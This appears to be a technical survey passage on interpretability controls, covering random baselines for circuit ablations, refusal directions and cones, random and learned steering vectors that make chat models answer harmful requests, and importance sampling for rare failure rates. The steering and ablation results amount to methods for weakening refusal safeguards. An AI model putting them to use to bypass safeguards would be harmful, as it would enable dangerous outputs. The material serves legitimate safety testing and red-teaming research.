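A random control can also expose a bad explanation. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to choose between values that the prompt gave for different contexts. Replacing the activation's component along a contrast direction with its value from another run scored 0.583 on a measure of control over the choice, but so did using a random direction. Without the random control, the first score might have looked like partial success. Optimisation found a subspace of at most four dimensions that gave full control, so the model held the information in a few directions that the contrast method had missed.

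### Random baselines for circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of components that, according to an explanation, carries out a task. A researcher can remove the circuit to see whether it is necessary for the task, or remove everything else to see whether it is sufficient. Both tests need a random baseline, since removing any large set of components does some damage and some random sets perform the task well alone.

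In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to distinguish sprays of particles produced by top quarks from background sprays, and identified a circuit of six of its 16 attention heads. With the other ten heads switched off, the model ranked a top-quark spray above a background one 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the full model. They also tested 200 random sets of six heads, which averaged 86.9%. Eight of these sets did at least as well as the circuit.

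There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. If 4% of these sets match the circuit, there are about 320 matches, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 620. The circuit is better than most sets but far from unique, and Rai and Ganguly conclude that the model is somewhat redundant. Random sampling worked well here because matching sets were common. With so few heads, a researcher could instead test every set.

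In a larger model, random draws can miss many more sets of heads that matter, even when no draw matches the chosen set. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) picked the five heads of GPT-2 small that mattered most in a copying task and compared them on new data with 1,000 random draws of heads. The chosen five had a much larger effect, with a p-value of 0.001, about the smallest that 1,000 draws can give. But GPT-2 small has 481 million possible sets of five heads, and by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of them, or 1.4 million sets, could still matter as much.

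Huang also found an error in a common way of ablating heads. Zeroing a head's output after the model has mixed the heads together does not isolate that head. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the correct one, and the two rankings had none of their top five heads in common. A random control ablated in the same way would not have revealed the error.

Removing a circuit can also do more damage than removing a random baseline even when the circuit isn't specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models. Their random baseline had the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit but came from outside it. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the baseline, but removing another task's circuit did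 nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points.

The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that probably do general work for any task. The random baseline excluded these blocks by design, so it couldn't show that they were general. Another task's circuit is a better control for a claim about one specific task.

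Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem, because they were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% and 78% for whole components under the two methods.

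### Parts that matter only together

Some behaviours change only when several parts go at once, and random ablation is very unlikely to find the right combination. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. If a safeguard in such a model failed only after the removal of three particular heads, all 1,024 single ablations would come out clean, and so would all 523,776 pairs. The number of possible triples is

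$$\binom{1024}{3} = \frac{1024 \times 1023 \times 1022}{6} = 178{,}433{,}024,$$

so a random triple would be the right one once in about 178 million tries. Removing more heads at a time improves the odds:

| Heads removed at random | Chance of including all three | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 178 million | 535 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 30 | 1 in 44,000 | 132,000 |
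| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 3,300 |
| 300 | 1 in 40 | 119 |

Removing 100 heads, like a long random push, may garble the output for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. If the model still works well enough to judge, the tester can restore the heads one at a time, removing again any head whose return brings the safeguard back. This finds the three heads in about 100 more tests.

Such combinations arise when a model has backups. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that when they removed the GPT-2 small heads that copy the right name into the answer, other heads took over. Ablating one head then makes it look less important than it is. Backups that compensate fully also defeat a step-by-step search, because the first two removals change nothing and the tester can't tell which heads to choose. If each of the three removals weakened the safeguard a little, the tester could choose the best head at each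 step and find all three in 3,069 tests.

Jiang found a similar redundancy among directions in a single layer. In the simplest case, a model stores the same number $y$ in two coordinates, as $h = (y, y)$. If a probe reads the first coordinate and the researcher deletes that coordinate, $y is still in the second. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. After deleting the direction that a probe had found, he trained a new probe on what remained, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked.

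Jiang then repeated the deletion until no probe could read the variable or he had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. On a third task, involving nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions removed 31% to 64%, so he compared sets of 32 instead. For the transformer, deleting the chosen set of 32 removed 83%, and deleting the random set removed 4%.

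### Searching for directions and inputs

A researcher who wants to know whether other directions matter can search for them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did this for refusal. Their method starts from a random direction and uses gradients to improve it on three goals:

1. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests.
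2. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.
3. Removing it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The third goal limits general damage, which a random control can only measure afterwards. Removing the resulting directions worked about as well as removing the contrast directions, and it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test by about 40% less.

The team then looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures, with non-negative weights, would also control refusal. The mixtures of each set form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested, although mixtures from the larger cones often worked poorly in the smaller models. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from inside it. Random sampling is efficient there because the search has already narrowed the space. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, a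 direction drawn from the whole space would typically have an overlap of only $\sqrt{5/5120} \approx 0.03$ with the five-dimensional subspace containing a cone.

Removing one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore penalized this interference during training, and still found several directions that weakened refusal significantly more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together prevented more refusals than removing the contrast direction. Removing several contrast directions from different layers had not produced this improvement. The number of independent mechanisms remains uncertain because the team trained all the directions on the same target answers, which it had generated using the contrast direction.

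Later work supports the view that a single direction is too simple an explanation. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same search to whether a model answers simple factual questions truthfully. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing any direction sampled from a five-dimensional cone switched every answer from true to false. In Gemma 2 2B, a two-dimensional cone worked equally well, but with five dimensions the rate fell to 27%. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

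Researchers can also search for inputs on which an explanation fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tests three published circuits by looking for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Two of the three failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from their own task, a failure that an average over many inputs can hide. The paper also calculates how many random inputs are enough to bound a high percentile of the error, but finding the worst inputs beyond that percentile still takes a directed search.

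A good explanation of a model can guide the search for inputs that make it fail. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which most connections are zero, so that people can follow the circuits by hand. One circuit decides how many brackets should close a list in Python code. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

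## Steering a model's activations at random

Ablating a random direction removes very little of an activation, so the test is weak however often the tester repeats it. Adding a random vector avoids that limit, because the tester can make the vector as long as necessary. For a random direction $u$ and a chosen strength $c$, the tester replaces each token's residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer with

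$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the activations there. The model then answers as usual. The tester compares the answer with the unsteered one, draws a new $u$ and repeats.

### Choosing the length

The result depends heavily on $c$, and a steering vector's length is hard to interpret without $\mu$. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) measured activations in six chat models and found that their length grows roughly exponentially with depth. A vector that is much longer than the activations in an early layer may therefore be negligible in a late one.

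A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one $c$ times as long rotates the activation by about $\arctan c$. The angle matters because current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP block, so the blocks respond mainly to its direction.

| Strength $c$ | Angle turned | Cosine with the original activation |
|---|---|---|
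| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 37° | 0.80 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 |

At $c = 2$, the random vector contributes more to the next block's input than the prompt does. A change in behaviour at that strength may only show that so much noise disrupts the model.

### Early evidence that random directions do little

Turner and colleagues, who popularised steering vectors in 2023, observed that adding a random vector to a model's activations usually changed at most the wording of its text. Many researchers have since used random vectors as a control.

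Vu and Nguyen ran such a control on refusal. They picked a plane that contains the refusal direction and rotated the part of each activation that lies in it. As they turned the target angle through a full circle, all six models went from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back, although Gemma 2 9B changed least. When they used a random plane instead, the rotation had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

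This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In 4,096 dimensions, that part typically has only $\sqrt{2/4096}$, or 2.2%, of the activation's length when the plane is random. Even a half turn within the plane rotates the whole activation by only about 2.5 degrees. The control changed activations almost as little as a random ablation would, although Vu and Nguyen applied it before every attention and MLP block.

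### Activation plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used much larger rotations. In their main experiment, they turned the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They repeated this on 30 snippets of web text and took the median.

Small rotations had almost no effect on the later layer. This range of angles is called an *activation plateau*. The response climbs beyond the plateau, and the *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which the response passes a set threshold. Directions for gender and wealth, found by contrasting matched sentences, produced a stronger response than random directions. The difference held at every angle for at least 63% of the snippets. Rotating by 30 degrees towards the low-wealth direction turned a neutral opening sentence into a story about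 a man too poor to buy food.

A stronger response could just mean that some directions carry more weight than others. To test whether the model treats these particular directions as special, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. Suppose the plateau breaks at angle $\alpha_1$ along one direction and $\alpha_2$ along the other. For a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, they fitted the breaking angle $\alpha$ to

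$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p} = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, only the overall size of the push matters after each direction is scaled by its sensitivity, so a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as either one alone. If $p$ is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push. As $p$ approaches infinity, the plateau breaks only when the push along one direction is enough by itself.

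| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Learned for largest effect | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The differences between random texts are the most demanding control. Like the contrastive directions, they come from real activations, but the paired texts share no concept. As the experimenters rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Contrastive directions also gave values of $p$ above 2 in five other models and at other layers.

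The exponent $p = 2.3$ is close to 2. By the formula, an even mixture of $k$ equally sensitive directions needs a push $k^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a push along one of them. For two directions, that is only 5% larger. A random direction is roughly a mixture of all the directions in the space, so for $k = 4{,}096$ a random push must be about 1.7 times as large.

| $p$ | Mixture of 2 directions | Mixture of 4,096 directions |
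|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 4 |
| Infinity | 1.41 | 64 |

The bottom row is the $\sqrt{d}$ penalty from earlier sections, which applies when a failure depends on one direction alone. The measured exponent implies a far smaller penalty. The last column is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only pairs. The true exponent may also be higher than the measured one. In a small artificial network whose features the experimenters knew exactly, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. Contrastive directions in a language model may be off by a similar amount.

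Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim read these results as evidence that the models correct errors. A model with more features than dimensions has to suppress the interference between them while still responding to real features. A response with $p = 2$ could not do this, because it is a quadratic form with at most $d$ independent sensitivities and so can't favour more than $d$ directions. They also accept other explanations, such as that the network may simply have learned to pull unusual activations back to the region where activations normally lie. A high exponent also doesn't identify a feature, since their early searches for directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

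The experiment's main limitation for a safety tester is that it counted any change in the later activations. A push can break the plateau but change only the topic, and a push that weakens refusal might need to be shorter or longer.

### Learning the vector instead of drawing it

In 2024, Mack and Turner published a gradient-guided alternative to random steering called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". It searches for the vector $\theta$ of a fixed length $R$ that most changes the activations at a later layer:

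$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\; \sum_t \big\lVert z_t(\theta) - z_t(0) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t(\theta)$ is the later activation of token $t$ when $\theta$ is added at an early layer. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a random vector of length $R$.
2. Run the model on one or a few prompts and measure how much the later activations change.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the vector so that they change more, and rescale it to length $R$.
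4. Repeat until the change stops growing.
5. Search again for a new vector perpendicular to all those found so far.

The tester doesn't have to say what kind of failure to look for. On one harmful request to a 14-billion-parameter chat model, most of 32 learned vectors only reworded the refusal, but two made the model comply with other harmful requests as well. Random vectors of the same length typically did no more than reword the answer. (The next section covers steering as a way to make failures common enough to count.)

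The search can still miss failures that barely change the later activations, because it rewards large changes rather than harmful ones. Mack and Turner planted a fault in a small model that made it multiply instead of add only when a problem contained two particular numbers, and their search did not find it. The result also depends on the starting vector and on $R$, which they tuned by hand.

### More than 800 directions with one effect

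Later work with the same method complicates the idea that each behaviour depends on a few directions. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from a learned vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, even when asked how to build a bomb. The experimenter then used gradient descent to find a perpendicular vector that produced the same activations in later layers, then another perpendicular to both, and so on.

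The model has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors began shrinking to zero, and most of the first 800 or so made the model write code. A random direction has a root-mean-square overlap of $\sqrt{800/2048} \approx 0.63$ with an 800-dimensional subspace. If any mixture of the vectors worked, random steering would easily produce the behaviour.

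But mixtures mostly did not work. The average of the first two vectors sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. Whether a random draw works therefore depends on its overlap with the closest single vector, which is typically about 0.07.

The new vectors were also much longer than the original, which had a length of 7. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. The search put no penalty on length, so shorter vectors that work may exist. So far, the result suggests that a behaviour can depend on few directions when the vectors are short and on hundreds when they are long. The number also varied by behaviour. Vectors that made the model talk like an alien species had far fewer close substitutes than those for code.

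### Random vectors that weaken refusal

The main evidence against dismissing random steering comes from *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that adding random vectors to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon chat models raised the share of harmful requests they answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The paper's first version, from 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%.

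The first experiment used a single request for bomb-making instructions and 1,000 random vectors, with steering strengths $c$ from 0.25 to 2. Falcon3-7B's compliance rate peaked at $c = 0.75$, where 3% of the vectors made it comply. Stronger steering made its output incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B's rate reached 18%, but only at $c = 2$. For Llama, vectors worked best when added in the middle layers and were much less effective in late layers.

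For the main test, they used the 100 harmful requests in the public benchmark JailbreakBench and 1,000 random vectors per model at the middle layer. They set $c$ to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. At these strengths the models kept most of their general ability, and Llama lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They added the vector to all prompt and answer tokens except special tokens, and used greedy decoding.

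On average, a random vector made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 4.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 3.8%. For Llama, the rate ranged from 0.1% for requests about economic harm or sexual content to 13% for fraud. For a request with Llama's average compliance rate, trying 64 random vectors gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. At a rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 vectors.

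Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers and counted incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so the failures are not just gibberish. To check the judge, the team had people assess one flagged Llama answer for each of the 100 requests. The people agreed with 94 of the flags, so false alarms explain little of the result.

The results lack a comparison with ordinary repeated sampling. The 0% baseline comes from one greedy answer per request, but Llama-3.1-8B can produce harmful answers to many requests if a tester samples it often enough. Some of the random vectors may only have triggered an answer that was already fairly likely. Drawing 1,000 unsteered answers per request at temperature 1.0 would show how much the steering added.

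### Are those failures concentrated?

An average of 4.6% could arise if every direction were slightly dangerous, or if 4.6% of directions broke every prompt and the rest broke none. Korznikov and colleagues report that 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke at least five prompts. We can compare this count with the 4.6% average because both are for Llama-3.1-8B, steered at the same layer and strength.

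If every direction had the same 4.6% chance on every prompt, the number of prompts that one vector breaks would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more would be

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{100}{j}\,0.046^{\,j}\,0.954^{\,100-j} \approx 0.49.$$

About 490 vectors should then have broken five or more prompts. Chance would move that count by about 16 either way, so the observed 387 is clearly too low. The total number of failures is the same, so they must be concentrated in fewer vectors. Differences between prompts can't explain the gap, because mixing easy and hard prompts leaves the expected share of vectors that break five or more close to one half.

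However, the concentration is mild. Suppose instead that the danger of a direction follows an exponential distribution, with many directions well below the average and a few far above it. That distribution predicts 374 vectors that break at least five prompts. The most dangerous tenth of the directions would cause a third of the failures, and the safer half would still cause 15%.

The team also tested 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features on Llama, at a somewhat later layer, and again found an average of 4.6%. For these features, more of the counts are available, and they fit the exponential distribution well.

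| Prompts broken, out of 100 | Expected, equal danger | Expected, exponential | Observed, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 991 | 821 | 817 |
| At least 5 | 489 | 374 | 353 |
| At least 25 | 0 | 7 | 7 or more |
| At least 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 668 instead of 353, but 353 fits the other numbers much better.) The most harmful features had harmless-sounding labels, such as modal verbs or "brand identity", so a tester could not have identified them by label.

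The same check is of little use for Qwen2.5-7B. With an average of 3.8%, 331 vectors would be expected to break at least five prompts if all vectors were equally dangerous, and 311 if danger followed the exponential distribution. The observed count of 313 is compatible with both. The five-prompt threshold is too close to the average to detect concentration well, and the number of vectors that broke no prompts would be more informative.

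These are open-weight models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But on Llama at this strength, a test with a few hundred random vectors would find many of the failures, because they are not confined to a few directions that random draws would miss.

### Does the refusal direction explain it?

An obvious explanation is that a random vector breaks refusal when it happens to point against the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, 4.6% of random directions have a cosine below −0.026 with the refusal direction. At $c = 0.75$, a vector at that threshold moves the activation against the refusal direction by only 2% of the activation's length. If that caused the failures, a 2% push directly against the refusal direction would break refusal on a typical prompt, which a tester could easily check.

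The results across prompts also count against the idea that a single direction controls refusal. If one did, and prompts differed only in how far activations had to be pushed along it, any vector that made the model comply with a hard prompt would also work on all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind. Vectors that worked on a prompt in one category of harm were rarely more likely than average to work on a prompt in another.

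They also found an average cosine of 0.027 between the refusal direction and the 30 most harmful sparse-autoencoder features. The seven features that broke the most prompts had cosines between −0.022 and 0.024, about what one would expect from random directions. They conclude that simple alignment with the refusal direction is not the main mechanism. But this check covered only the most harmful features and none of the random vectors. A stronger test would check whether, across all 1,000 random vectors, those with more overlap with the refusal direction broke more prompts.

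Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, ran a test of that kind on contrastive vectors and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured how vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, changed the success rate of simple jailbreaks in six models. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. For an attack that tells the model how to begin its answer, the correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and the change in success rate was −0.92 or stronger in five of the six models, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

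Each of those correlations is based on nine vectors, and a second experiment weakens the causal claim. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it, the effect on the attack success rate typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts the harm much better than it explains it. The vectors may share other harmful components that tend to accompany this overlap, or later layers may rebuild the component the team removed.

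In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for a better direction to remove from the steering vector $v$. They used gradients to learn a unit vector $r$, subtracted the component of $v$ along $r$, and rescaled the result to the original length of $v$. They aimed to preserve refusals of harmful requests while requiring that the steering vector keep its intended effect and not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over three traits and seven attack settings.

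| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the steering vector. The procedure allows another explanation, because the subtraction can also add a new direction when $r$ is free and the length is restored. Let $\hat{v}$ be $v$ scaled to length one, and write $r = \cos\beta\,\hat{v} + \sin\beta\,s$, where $\beta$ is the angle between $r$ and $v$ and $s$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The result then points along $\sin\beta\,\hat{v} - \cos\beta\,s$. Choosing $r$ can therefore add any direction perpendicular to $v$, including one that strengthens refusal. In both Qwen models, the attack success rate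 ended up below that of the unsteered model, which removing a harmful component alone would not normally achieve.

The directions learned for different traits in the same model were related but not identical, with cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector that was not used in the search cut the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points. This is better evidence for a shared component, since the change could not have been tailored to that vector.

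### What could reconcile the results

One group of experiments used contrastive vectors, which can overlap substantially with the refusal direction, so even a fairly short one can shift refusal. Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors, which barely overlap with that direction, and had to make them half to three quarters as long as the activation. At that length, effects that are negligible for short vectors may dominate.

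To see how, let $F(h)$ be a score for how strongly the model tends to refuse. For a steering vector $v$ that is not too long,

$$F(h+v) \approx F(h) + g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top} H v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. The first-order term, $g \cdot v$, depends on overlap with one direction. For random vectors of length $\ell$, it averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\ell\,\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The second-order term averages $\ell^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2d$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in all $d$ directions. It grows with the square of the length, and many weak contributions can add up to a large one. A long random vector could therefore weaken refusal without pointing against the refusal direction.

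Reversing a vector separates the first-order effect from the second-order effect, because only the first-order term changes sign. In Li and Kasneci's results for an attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases, Qwen2.5-7B follows the first-order pattern. Steering at a multiplier of 1.5 raised the attack's success rate by 27.3 percentage points, and steering at −1.5 lowered it by 17.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, both raised it, by 36.7 and 13.2 points. At a multiplier of 0.5 in either direction, the increases were only 6.0 and 1.9 points. Korznikov and colleagues also found that Llama had the highest average failure rate under random steering.

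A vector's effect also depends on the prompt, because both $g$ and $H$ depend on the activation $h$. A vector that weakens refusal of one request may strengthen it for another, which would explain why random vectors transferred so poorly between categories. Li and colleagues averaged over 100 requests, often with an attack already pushing the model towards compliance. Averaging hides differences between requests and leaves their common effect, where a shared refusal direction would be easiest to see.

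Random vectors might cause failures because they overlap with a single direction, the refusal direction, or because the model's response to steering is curved. A tester can distinguish these causes by running each vector and its negative separately on the same prompts. If overlap is the cause, the negative of a vector that breaks the model's refusal of a prompt should almost never break that refusal too. If curvature is the cause, both will often break it, and removing the refusal direction from the vectors will not make them safe.

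## Estimating failure rates with importance sampling

A steering vector that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request shows that the model can fail, but not how often it fails when nobody steers it. Prompt searches and gradient attacks have the same limitation. A directed search picks cases that look likely to fail, so the share that fail depends mostly on how good the search is. If a search succeeds on its fifth attempt, the failure rate in ordinary use could be one in ten or one in ten billion.

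Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use by drawing from a *proposal distribution* in which failures are common. The tester weights each failure by its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. Suppose an unsafe copy of a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 draws and the real model gives it once in 100,000. The tester then counts each such answer from the copy as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

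### The estimator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives the answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability under the proposal. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate $Q$ unchanged:

$$Q = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The second sum is an average over draws from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it from $k$ such draws:

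$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Every term has the expected value $Q$, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of draws, provided that $q(x) > 0$ for every failure the real model can produce. If the proposal can never produce some of these failures, the estimate leaves them out and is too low on average. This can happen by accident if the tester runs the unsafe copy with a top-p filter and the real model without one, because the filter removes unlikely tokens from the copy's answers and makes some failures impossible to draw.

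For a language model, each weight is a product with one factor per token:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

Small differences between the two models therefore build up. If the ratio is 1.05 at every token, the weight is 1.6 after 10 tokens and about 17,000 after 200.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)} - Q^2\right),$$

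which is zero for the proposal $q^*(x) = p(x)\,h(x)/Q$. Every draw from $q^*$ is a failure with weight exactly $Q$, so a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can build $q^*$ directly, because its formula contains the unknown rate. It does show what to aim for, which is a proposal that fails often and produces the different failures in the same proportions as the real model.

### An example with one kind of failure, then two

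Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. An unsafe copy gives the same harmful answers half the time, in the same proportions, so each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 draws the copy produces about 250 harmful answers, and the estimate comes out near 0.0001. If $r$ is the failure rate under the proposal, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r\,k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.5 \times 500}} \approx 4.5\%.$$

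For naive sampling, $r$ is 0.0001, and the same formula gives an error of about 450%. About 95% of naive tests of this size would find no failures, and the rest would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of at least 20. Naive sampling would need about five million draws to reduce the error to 4.5%.

Now suppose the model also produces a second kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, but the unsafe copy produces that kind only once in a million. Perhaps the real model usually fails by refusing and then explaining in dangerous detail what not to do, while the copy hardly ever refuses. The true failure rate is now 0.0011.

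In 99.95% of tests with 500 draws, the second failure never appears. The estimate is then about 0.0001, 11 times too low, yet the standard error calculated from the draws is still about 4.5%. In the remaining tests, a single answer with a weight of 1,000 adds 2 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure rate of 200%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one. Naive sampling would do better here because 500 plain draws have a 39% chance of including the second failure.

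Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that separate these problems:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q})}{Q^2} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first part is large when failures are rare under the proposal. The second depends on $\chi^2$, which measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the real mix. In the example with two failures, the first part is 1 and the second is about 826,000. The tester can learn only the first part from the draws, because the evidence for the second is in answers the tester hasn't seen.

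Common warning signs fail for the same reason. Testers often compute an effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate. Here all the observed failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) show that with too few draws, an estimate from a poor proposal settles on the probability of only part of the event being estimated. In the example, that part is the first kind of failure.

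Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate that importance sampling needs roughly $e^D$ draws, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the real model's distribution over failures. Here $e^D$ is 2 with one kind of failure and about 220,000 with both. It is only a rough guide, since a tester needs a million draws on average to see the second failure even once. A tester also can't calculate $D$ without already knowing about the missing failure.

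### Looking for failures that the proposal misses

The simplest protection is to take some draws from the real model. For each draw, the tester uses the real model with probability $\delta$ and the proposal otherwise, then weights every answer by the mixture:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{(1-\delta)\,q(x) + \delta\,p(x)} \le \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) attributes this defensive mixture to Hesterberg. With it, no weight can exceed $1/\delta$, however badly the proposal matches the model. The table shows the mixture applied to 500 draws in the example.

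| Share of plain draws | Relative error, first failure only | Relative error, both failures | Chance of seeing the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 4,100% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 400% | 5% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 180% | 22% |
| All | 450% | 135% | 39% |

Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original distribution instead of the proposal barely increases the error if the proposal is good, and cuts it tenfold if the proposal is bad. But 50 draws from the original distribution are far too few to reliably find a failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

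If none of those plain draws fails, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the total failure rate. Importance sampling may give a much lower estimate, but that estimate depends on the proposal covering the important failures.

A second protection is to use several proposals built in different ways, such as steering, fine-tuning and an altered system prompt. Suppose a second unsafe copy produces the second kind of failure half the time and the first kind once in a million draws. Used separately, the two copies will usually give estimates of 0.0001 and 0.001, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is missing some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two copies steered along the same refusal direction at different strengths may well miss the same failures.

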